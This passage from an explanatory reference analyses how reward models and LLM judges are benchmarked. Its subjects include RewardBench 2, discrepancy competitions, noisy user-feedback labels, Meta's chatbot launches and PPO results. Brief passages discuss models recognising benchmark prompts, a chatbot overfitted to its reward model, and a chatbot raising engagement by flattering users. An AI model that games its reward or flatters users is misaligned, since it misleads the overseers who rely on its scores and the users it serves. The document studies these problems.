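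Errors are unlikely to be independent, because all three comparisons share the same correct response. A model that scores this response too low tends to get several comparisons wrong at once, which leaves fewer items with at least one error. If the scores of correct and wrong responses follow two normal distributions with the same spread, 94.3% accuracy on pairs corresponds to about 87% when choosing among four responses. If the model always picks correctly on most prompts and picks at random on the rest, it corresponds to about 91%. The format would then explain between 3 and 10 points, where 10 assumes full independence.

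The two benchmarks also calculate their totals differently. RewardBench 2 takes a plain average of its six sections, so the 160 items on precise instructions together count as much as the 495 on focus. The Ties section has its own rule, which for a question such as "Name a color of the rainbow" gives a model credit for scoring every right answer above every wrong one and for keeping the gap between right and wrong answers larger than the spread among the right ones.

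The Skywork model's average depends heavily on the mix of tasks. The model scored 37.5 on precise instructions, a skill that RewardBench doesn't test separately, and between 67.2 and 96.9 on the other sections. Without the precise instructions section, its average would be 82.9, close to the 84 expected from the format alone if errors are independent. The drop therefore mainly supports the explanation that the old benchmark had easier items. Inflation is still possible because the format estimate is rough, but the drop can't be used to measure it.

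The section scores also give little sign that the model consistently does worse on users' prompts. Both its second-best section, Focus (91.7), and its worst, on precise instructions, consist of users' prompts. However, the rejected responses in Focus may be easy to spot, and the rules added to the precise-instruction prompts make them look less like ordinary requests.

### Did developers tune their models to the first version?

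Malik and colleagues describe the weaker agreement between the two versions for outside models as a sign of possible "metric capture." Tuning to the first version may have raised those models' scores until they no longer tracked general quality. The team had not tuned its own models to either benchmark.

The correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. Scores on the two versions correlate at 0.97 among 17 of the team's own models, but three of these score badly because the team deliberately trained them on reversed preferences. Without those three, the correlation is about 0.90. For eight outside reward models whose scores Liu and colleagues list, it is about 0.84. Outside models on a leaderboard also tend to have similar high scores, and a narrow range of scores lowers a correlation even without any tuning.

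Comparing individual models gives somewhat better evidence. The table compares each model's actual accuracy in a choice of four with an estimate, calculated by cubing its RewardBench score.

| Grader | RewardBench | Estimate for four responses | RewardBench 2 | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1 | 86.0 | 76.5 | −9.5 |
| Skywork 27B, cleaned data | 94.3 | 83.9 | 75.3 | −8.6 |
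| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 90.4 | 73.9 | 66.5 | −7.4 |
| InternLM2-20B | 90.2 | 73.4 | 56.3 | −17.1 |
| Malik and colleagues' model from Llama 3.1 8B | 88.9 | 70.3 | 72.6 | +2.3 |
| Malik and colleagues' model from Tulu 3 8B | 85.9 | 63.4 | 68.0 | +4.6 |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 86.7 | 65.2 | 64.9 | −0.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge | 84.2 | 59.7 | 64.7 | +5.0 |

The four outside reward models score well below the estimate, while the team's own models and the two general-purpose judges roughly match or exceed it. The most useful comparison is between ArmoRM and the team's Llama model. They differ by only 1.5 points on RewardBench, but their order reverses on its successor, where the gap is 6.1 points, a pattern that metric capture would produce.

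Other causes are also possible. ArmoRM starts from the older Llama 3, and Malik and colleagues found that the starting model strongly affects scores on RewardBench 2. The estimate also fits judges poorly, because a judge can read all four responses together and the team reported the better of two prompting methods for each judge. If capture did occur, it most likely came through memorised items and artifacts of the first version. Models' ability to recognise test prompts may also have contributed, because most prompts in the new version don't come from published tests.

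Judges may come to be tuned to RewardBench 2, as they were to the original RewardBench. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) uses 500 items from RewardBench 2 to improve written instructions for judges and tests them on the remaining 1,263. This split keeps the test items out of the tuning, but the tuned instructions can still include guidance that helps only on items built by the same methods.

### Testing reward models where they disagree

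Any fixed benchmark can become a target, so Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, choose new items for each pair of reward models they compare. They first rescale each model's scores to run from 0 to 1 across the whole dataset. For models A and B and responses a₁ and a₂ to the same prompt, they then calculate

D = |[s_A(a₁) − s_A(a₂)] − [s_B(a₁) − s_B(a₂)]|

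If model A scores the two responses 0.9 and 0.3 and model B scores them 0.4 and 0.6, D is |0.6 − (−0.2)| = 0.8. The ten comparisons with the highest D are kept for each pair of models, and Claude Sonnet 4 decides which response is better in each. The model that agrees with Claude wins the comparison, and a Bradley-Terry model turns the wins into a ranking. With ten reward models, there are 45 pairs and 450 comparisons. The table shows the seven competing models that rank highest on RewardBench 2.

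| Reward model | Place on RewardBench 2 | Place in the competition | Agreement with the judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 10 | 24.9% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 8B | 2 | 7 | 37.6% |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 3 | 2 | 74.8% |
| Skywork V1 27B, original data | 4 | 1 | 91.6% |
| Skywork V2, Llama 3.2 3B | 5 | 9 | 26.0% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 6 | 4 | 49.9% |
| Skywork V1 8B, original data | 7 | 6 | 44.1% |

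The method selects cases where two models prefer different responses, so when one is right the other is wrong, and the average agreement over all ten models is 50%. The percentages therefore only rank the models against each other on unusual cases. An agreement of 24.9% doesn't mean that a model is wrong on three-quarters of ordinary comparisons.

Nearly all the change in ranking comes from the three Skywork V2 models, while the other four keep almost the same order. The V2 models share their training data, so a common trait probably explains their fall, possibly tuning to benchmarks. Recognizing prompts as tests is a poor explanation, because Luo and colleagues took their prompts from six public tests, including MMLU and GSM8K, and had a language model rewrite them into more complex versions, which should look at least as much like tests as the originals.

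Taste could also explain it. In one published example, both answers correctly explain that lemmings don't follow each other off cliffs, but a Skywork model preferred the shorter answer and Claude preferred the more detailed one. RewardBench 2 mostly tests whether a response is correct, so a model could do well there and still lose many comparisons like this one. On 200 comparisons, Claude agreed with the majority of three human researchers 94.5% of the time, so the preference isn't peculiar to Claude. The two tests don't seem to conflict outright, since training another reward model on 4,500 of Claude's verdicts raised its average on RewardBench 2 from 56.8 to 58.0, going by the section scores, though the published total is 59.9.

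The rescaling may also put some models at a disadvantage. If a reward model's average score varies widely between prompts, its overall range is wide, and dividing by that range makes its margins within each prompt small. D is then large mainly on pairs where the other model strongly prefers one response, and a model is more likely to be right when its preference is strong. A signal that depends only on the prompt could therefore lower a model's rank in this competition, even though it can't change which of two responses the model prefers. Luo and colleagues found similar rankings in five runs with different prompts, so chance is unlikely to explain the reshuffling. But every run used the rescaling, so the similarity between runs doesn't show whether the rescaling affected the rankings.

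## Performance on real users' prompts and in training

Most of the tests described so far come with labeled answers, but real traffic doesn't, because a user reads a single response and nobody records whether a different one would have been better. To test a grader on users' prompts, researchers take labels from users' later reactions, paid raters or another model. Labels from all three sources contain errors, which lower the grader's measured accuracy even if it grades responses to users' prompts as well as it grades responses to benchmark prompts.

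### How noisy labels lower measured accuracy

Suppose a grader picks the better response with probability a, a label marks the better response with probability q, and their errors are independent. The grader and the label agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

measured accuracy = aq + (1 − a)(1 − q)

A grader that is right 90% of the time scores 66% against labels that are right 70% of the time (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3), and label errors account for the entire 24-point drop.

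Noise can matter about this much in practice. In an experiment reported in *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a report on Meta's social chatbots, three annotators compared the same pairs of responses from user traffic. A reward model trained on the unanimous verdicts agreed with 70.9% of unanimous labels in the test data, but with only 59.0% of labels from one randomly chosen annotator. Before this training, the figures were 66.8% and 59.0%, so the single labels showed no improvement. Unanimous pairs are probably also easier to judge, so the 12-point difference reflects difficulty as well as label quality.

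Votes on Chatbot Arena are another source of labels. Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE; Frick and colleagues, 2024) uses them for half of its data and was an early attempt to connect reward benchmarks with the results of training. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) lists scores for eight conventional reward models, which range from 84.8% to 95.1% on RewardBench but only from 59.2% to 64.6% on these votes. The ranking also changes, with Athene-RM-8B last on RewardBench but first on the votes.

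Arena prompts are only partly real traffic, because people visit the site to compare models and may write prompts for that purpose. The same eight models also score low on the other half of PPE, between 60.6% and 64.4%, although the scoring method differs. That half consists of responses to MATH, MMLU and three other public tests, so low scores don't depend on having real users' prompts.

### Learning from users' reactions

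Peng and colleagues trained reward models on feedback from real conversations in WildChat, treating each user's next message as a possible comment on the previous response. In a sample of 10,000 such messages, the language model gpt-oss-120b classified 82% as neutral, 17% as negative and 1% as positive.

With so little praise to learn from, the team used five levels: explicit rejection, error correction, neutral, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction. Positive engagement includes relevant follow-up questions, though a user may also ask one because the answer was unclear. Two further steps changed some of the labels:

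- A neutral message became positive if it closely resembled a positive one within two turns. This added about 12,310 examples. The team checked the idea on 20 cases, and 90% supported it.
- A complaint about a refusal stopped counting against the response if gpt-oss-120b considered the refusal justified. This corrected about 572 labels.

After dropping the remaining neutral messages, the team had about 186,000 rated responses. These are single ratings from 1 to 4 rather than preference pairs, so the reward model learns to estimate the probabilities that a rating is above 1, above 2 and above 3. Its score is 1 plus the sum of these probabilities. If they are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6.

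The table compares the larger model, built on Qwen3 8B, with the eight conventional reward models.

| Benchmark | WildReward-8B | Range of the eight others | Models it beats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RewardBench | 86.0 | 84.8 to 95.1 | 1 |
| RM-Bench, easy | 83.5 | 70.5 to 92.2 | 3 |
| RM-Bench, normal | 78.4 | 71.5 to 80.0 | 7 |
| RM-Bench, hard | 69.7 | 42.1 to 62.8 | 8 |
| PPE, Arena votes | 62.5 | 59.2 to 64.6 | 4 |
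| PPE, correctness | 65.6 | 60.6 to 64.4 | 8 |
| JudgeBench | 66.0 | 59.7 to 70.2 | 5 |

WildReward does comparatively badly on RewardBench and best on RM-Bench's hard setting, where style favors the worse response. Peng and colleagues suggest that users tend to complain about long, wrong answers, which would train a reward model to give style less weight. The pattern also fits the suspicion that developers tuned conventional models to RewardBench. But the conventional models start from other, mostly older language models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training data. WildReward is also about average on the Arena votes, where one might expect a better result if learning from users were its main advantage.

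Users' reactions can also conflict with what a benchmark counts as correct. Without the 572 corrected labels, about 0.3% of the data, accuracy on RM-Bench fell from 90.4% to 28.5% on pairs in which the model should refuse, and rose from 72.0% to 97.0% on pairs in which it should help. These figures may be unstable, since leaving out only the extra positive examples also cut the refusal score, to 68.3%. Still, a reward model trained on uncorrected reactions will probably learn that users dislike refusals. Its poor score on refusals would then come from users and the benchmark disagreeing about what a good response is.

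The team also tested the models on 948 held-out WildChat responses, each labelled by whether the user reacted positively or negatively. WildReward had a clearly higher AUROC than the conventional models, but its training labels came from the same pipeline as the test labels, which gave it an advantage. The test also compares responses to different prompts, so a reward model could raise its AUROC just by recognising the types of task that users complain about most.

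Nie and colleagues encountered this shortcut in production. They trained models to predict reactions such as a thumbs-up and found that the ratio of positive to negative reactions varied widely between types of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image requests. A model could therefore predict reactions by detecting the type of conversation. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where thanks and flattery are common, and to withhold it from useful clarifying questions. After finding these biases, the team did not use such models as the reward in reinforcement learning, but kept them as an extra score for selecting training examples.

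### Reward models and live results at Meta

*CharacterFlywheel* is one of the few papers to compare reward models' results with what happened when real users received new versions of a chatbot. The team developed 15 versions for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For each update, reward models trained on annotators' preferences compared the new and old versions' responses to the same prompts. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the new version won.

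After the public launch, the team also ran a week-long randomised test of each version. Engagement breadth measured how regularly people used the chatbot, and engagement depth measured how much they used it, counting only people who used it at all. Seven of the eight versions tested improved on the previous one. Version 11 raised breadth by 4.47% and depth by 18.2%, and version 14 raised breadth by 8.8% and depth by 11.2%. Successful versions typically had win rates between 50% and 65%.

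Version 12 had the highest win rate on user traffic, 70.7%, but breadth barely changed (+0.05%) and depth fell by 2.9%. On internal traffic, which comes from staff and contractors trying out the chatbot, its win rate was only 43.7%. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had overfitted the chatbot to the reward model. They now aim for a win rate of about 60% and treat a rate above 65%, or a large gap between the rates on the two kinds of traffic, as a warning.

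In this case the misleading score came from real users' prompts, and the internal test gave the better warning. A win rate reflects how a reward model rates a chatbot that developers trained to score well with that kind of reward model, so it can be too high on any prompts. It doesn't measure the reward model's accuracy. Win rates may also have been too high before launch. People preferred each new version to its predecessor in 50.2% to 52.5% of comparisons, while the reward models rated it higher in 53.6% to 57.6%.

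The evidence for the 65% limit comes mainly from one failure. The three later versions stayed below the limit and did better, but the team changed other things too, including how often the chatbot used emojis. Engagement is also an imperfect measure of quality, since a chatbot could increase it by flattering people.

The reward models also quickly became less accurate on newer data. The table shows the accuracy of a model trained on data up to the September 2024 batch, tested on annotators' preferences from that batch and three later ones. Annotators either judged responses in recorded conversations or chatted with the character themselves.

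| Kind of data | September | October | November | December |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded conversations | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| Annotators' own chats | 60.8% | 50.3% | 50.0% | 51.3% |

Accuracy on the recorded conversations fell by 15 points from one batch to the next and then stayed about level. This suggests that the reward model had learned something specific to the batches it trained on, since a gradual change in people's tastes would have produced a steadier decline. Adding each new batch to the training data raised accuracy on that batch by 12 to 17 points. The batches were not public benchmarks and the annotation guidelines hardly changed, yet the drop was as large as many of the gaps that might otherwise suggest benchmark recognition.

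Offsets that depend on the prompt also distorted the selection of training prompts. The team wanted difficult prompts and at first chose those with the lowest average reward. But the reward models scored longer conversations lower, so this method selected four times too many role-play and romantic chats. The team switched to prompts whose responses varied most in score, a measure that such offsets don't affect.

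### When users or datasets change

The distribution of real traffic varies. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied how changes in WildChat's prompts affect models that write responses, not graders. They fine-tuned three base models on 27 sets of prompts and responses, each from one period, group of users or place. GPT-4o then judged each model's answers against those of a model trained on data from the same source as the test prompts.

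The MAUVE scores in the table below measure how similar two sets of text are, on a scale from 0 to 1. Random samples of WildChat prompts scored 0.96 against each other.

| What differs between training and test | MAUVE | Comparisons lost | Comparisons won |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Location | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

The paper's headline figure, a 73% average loss, is the average share of comparisons lost, not a 73% drop in quality. A model can lose most comparisons by a small margin.

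The size of the shift explains these results poorly. Prompts differed less between user groups than between periods, yet the loss rate was twice as high between groups. This may be partly because both models could train on the same early months in the tests over time, whereas their data came from separate sources in the tests across groups. Seegmiller and Preum also noticed that heavy users often submit variations on one template. A rival trained on the same group could have seen nearly identical prompts and benefited from memorising them, as well as from a better match. If graders are similarly sensitive, checking them on one group's traffic would be weak evidence of how they perform on another's, but the study didn't test this.

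Evidence on reward models comes from testing them on preference datasets other than the ones they were trained on. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies strong reward models trained on a weaker model's labels, but it also includes comparison models trained on the original labels. One of these, built on Llama 3.1 8B and trained on HelpSteer3, scored 79.3% on held-out HelpSteer3 pairs and 61.0% on Anthropic Helpful.

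The same base model scored 72.6% on Anthropic Helpful when trained on it, so the mismatch between training and test data accounts for about 12 points of this fall of about 18. The other 6 or 7 points remain even with matching training data, presumably because Anthropic Helpful is harder or has noisier labels. Averaged over all the pairs of datasets, which cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, the mismatch lowered scores by 5.2 points.

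Le and colleagues say they can't isolate one cause. HelpSteer3's prompts average 565 tokens and its preferred responses 389, compared with 162 and 56 for Anthropic Helpful. HelpSteer3 also has graded preferences from several annotators, while Anthropic Helpful has either-or choices. Any of these differences could make a reward model trained on benchmark-like data less accurate on real traffic, even if the model doesn't distinguish between the two.

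Penalising reward models whose activations drifted far from those of the original language model reduced the loss slightly. For models trained on a weaker model's labels, the penalty cut the average gap between them and a reward model trained on the target dataset from 6.4 points to 5.5. It might also help preserve a benchmark signal inherited from the base model, but nobody appears to have checked this.

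### Does benchmark accuracy predict results in use?

Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models in best-of-N selection. Tulu 3 8B SFT, an instruction-tuned model, wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and each reward model chose one. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the responses they chose. The benchmark's factuality section was the best single predictor of that quality, and its maths section was especially useful for predicting results on maths and coding tasks.

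The prompts for this test came from public benchmarks such as GSM8K, MATH and AlpacaEval 2, so it measures how reward models perform at a job, but not on real traffic. A high correlation also can't rule out inflation, because it would stay the same if recognising a benchmark raised every reward model's accuracy by five points. The result also depends on the model that writes the responses. Malik and colleagues tried stronger models, but more of those models' 16 responses were correct, which left too little for a reward model to improve.

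The team used 17 reward models in separate runs of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy (the model being trained) was again Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before training. The table groups the reward models by how well they matched the policy and its training prompts.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
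| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nine that match the policy and prompts | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Two trained only on Skywork data, with other prompts | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| Three trained on reversed preferences | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, raised the policy's average by only 0.4 points, to 54.5. A matching reward model that scored 49.8 raised it by 6.1 points, to 60.2. Among the nine matching reward models, a gap of almost 19 points on RewardBench 2 made almost no difference to the policy's average after PPO.

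Across all 17 runs, the correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and PPO results is about 0.72, by this reference's calculation from the published scores. It is positive only because of three reward models trained on reversed preferences. Among the other 14, the correlation is about −0.72, because the Llama-based models score highest on the benchmark but produce the worst policies. For the same 14, PPO results also correlate negatively with scores on the original RewardBench (about −0.8) and PPE's Arena votes (about −0.3). RewardBench 2 scores predict best-of-16 results better, with a correlation of about 0.65 among these 14 models. Any of these benchmarks can identify a very bad reward model, but none would have helped a developer choose among the other 14 for this PPO setup.

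Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model for reinforcement learning should come from the same lineage as the policy. They recommend copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself. Their evidence is narrow because it covers one policy and three reward models from one other lineage. The two lineages are also closely related, since Tulu 3 8B SFT and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both derive from the Llama 3.1 base model.

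The rule doesn't seem to hold for every training method. Peng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with online DPO, in which the model writes eight responses to each prompt and learns from the ones that the reward model scores highest and lowest. Training with WildReward, which is built on Qwen3, raised the model's average over six benchmarks from 58.1 to 62.6. Training with ArmoRM, which is built on Llama 3 and scores higher on RewardBench, raised it to 60.4. Online DPO uses only the ranking of the responses, whereas PPO also uses the size of the scores. The comparison covers just two reward models, and language models judged the responses on two of the six benchmarks.

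### How accurate graders can train poor models

The Llama-based reward models were the best in the PPO experiment at choosing among Tulu's responses, so they could evidently judge the policy as it was before training. The problem must have come from how PPO used their scores or how the policy's responses changed.

A reward model's rare mistakes can become common during training. Suppose it greatly overrates a kind of response that the policy writes once in 1,000 attempts. These responses hardly affect a benchmark score, and in best-of-16 selection at least one appears for only about 1.6% of prompts (1 − 0.999¹⁶), so the damage is small. Reinforcement learning makes them more likely each time one gets a high reward, until most answers may be of this kind, even though the reward model's benchmark accuracy hasn't changed.

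The scale of the scores matters too. PPO maximises the reward minus a penalty, β times a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. If two responses are equally likely at the start and their scores differ by m, the best possible policy under this rule prefers the higher-scoring one by odds of

exp(m/β) to 1

Malik and colleagues set β to 0.05. A score difference of 0.05 then gives odds of about 2.7 to 1, and a difference of 0.10 gives about 7.4 to 1. Two reward models that rank every pair identically can therefore train different policies if one has wider margins. Malik and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the spread of a reward model's scores affects training, independently of its accuracy. But the scale of the scores alone probably doesn't explain the poor results of the Llama-based models. Lowering β to 0.0325 has much the same effect as widening the margins,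 and it didn't close the gap.

Old prompts can have a similar effect to mismatched ones. Nie and colleagues trained the same starting model on prompts from the latest version's traffic and on prompts from earlier versions' traffic. In a live test, the model trained on recent prompts got 10.6% more engagement depth and 1.6% more breadth. The policy can also learn behavior that the reward model doesn't reward. When the team removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, the policy's average emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, apparently because it was imitating earlier turns in the conversations.

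People also want different things from the same request, but most reward benchmarks mark one response as better for everyone. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) starts with four responses in different styles to each task and adds prompts that call for each style, such as a precise legal definition or an explanation for teenagers. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, one of the best of the 24 reward models tested, picked the fitting response 70.0% of the time when comparing two responses and 49.2% of the time when choosing among all four. If its errors in the pairwise comparisons were independent, it would have succeeded among all four only about 34% of the time. Language models wrote the prompts, starting from existing benchmarks, so the test doesn't measure performance on real traffic. Its prompts also state what the user wants, which real requests often leave out. Without that information, even a perfect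 grader would sometimes choose a response that the user likes less.
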